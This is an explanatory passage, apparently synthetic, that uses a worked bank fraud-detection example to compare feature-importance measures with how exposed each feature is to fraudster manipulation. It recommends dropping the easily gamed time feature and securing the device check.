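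A fraudster can't alter the bank's records but can use software to imitate a known device, hide their location behind a proxy server, and wait on the payment page for up to 600 seconds before the session ends. Exposure here is the share of the 900 caught frauds that could get through after such changes.

| Feature or set | Permutation importance | Removal importance | Who can change it | Exposure |
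|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 12.8 points | 5 points | only the bank | 0% |
| Device | 18 points | 0 | fraudster, at some cost | 0% |
| Location | 18 points | 0 | fraudster, cheaply | 0% |
| Time on page | 0 | 0 | fraudster, by waiting | 67% |
| Device and location | 32.2 points | 24 points | fraudster | 56% |
| Location and time | 18 points | 0 | fraudster | 100% |

Waiting 600 seconds subtracts 6 points from the score. The classifier then misses every fraud it had caught except the 300 with all three warning signs, whose scores fall from 8 to 2. Hiding the location as well lowers those scores to 0. Device and location always agree in the test data, so a retrained classifier can use either in place of the other, and hiding only one of them doesn't make the classifier miss any fraud.

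A bank that prioritized features by importance might secure the device check first, for instance by installing a cryptographic key on each customer's phone. Exposure would remain at 100%, because fraudsters could still evade the classifier by hiding their location and waiting. Shortening the session to 300 seconds would stop fraudsters who only wait, but those who also hid their location could still get away with 56% of the frauds that the classifier would otherwise catch.

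The table supports dropping the time feature immediately. Doing so doesn't lower accuracy, and it reduces joint exposure, which counts everything a fraudster can change, from 100% to 56%. To exploit the remaining 56%, a fraudster has to change both device and location. Dropping both features would lower accuracy by 24 points, so the bank should keep them and secure the device check. Exposure to the listed changes is then zero if fraudsters can't copy the key, which the bank should test with an adaptive attack.

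The bank should also set up a way for customers to register new phones before it introduces the key. Otherwise, if 10% of the 980 genuine payments without warning signs came from a new device, the detector would wrongly flag another 98 payments and its accuracy would fall by 4.9 points, even without an attack.
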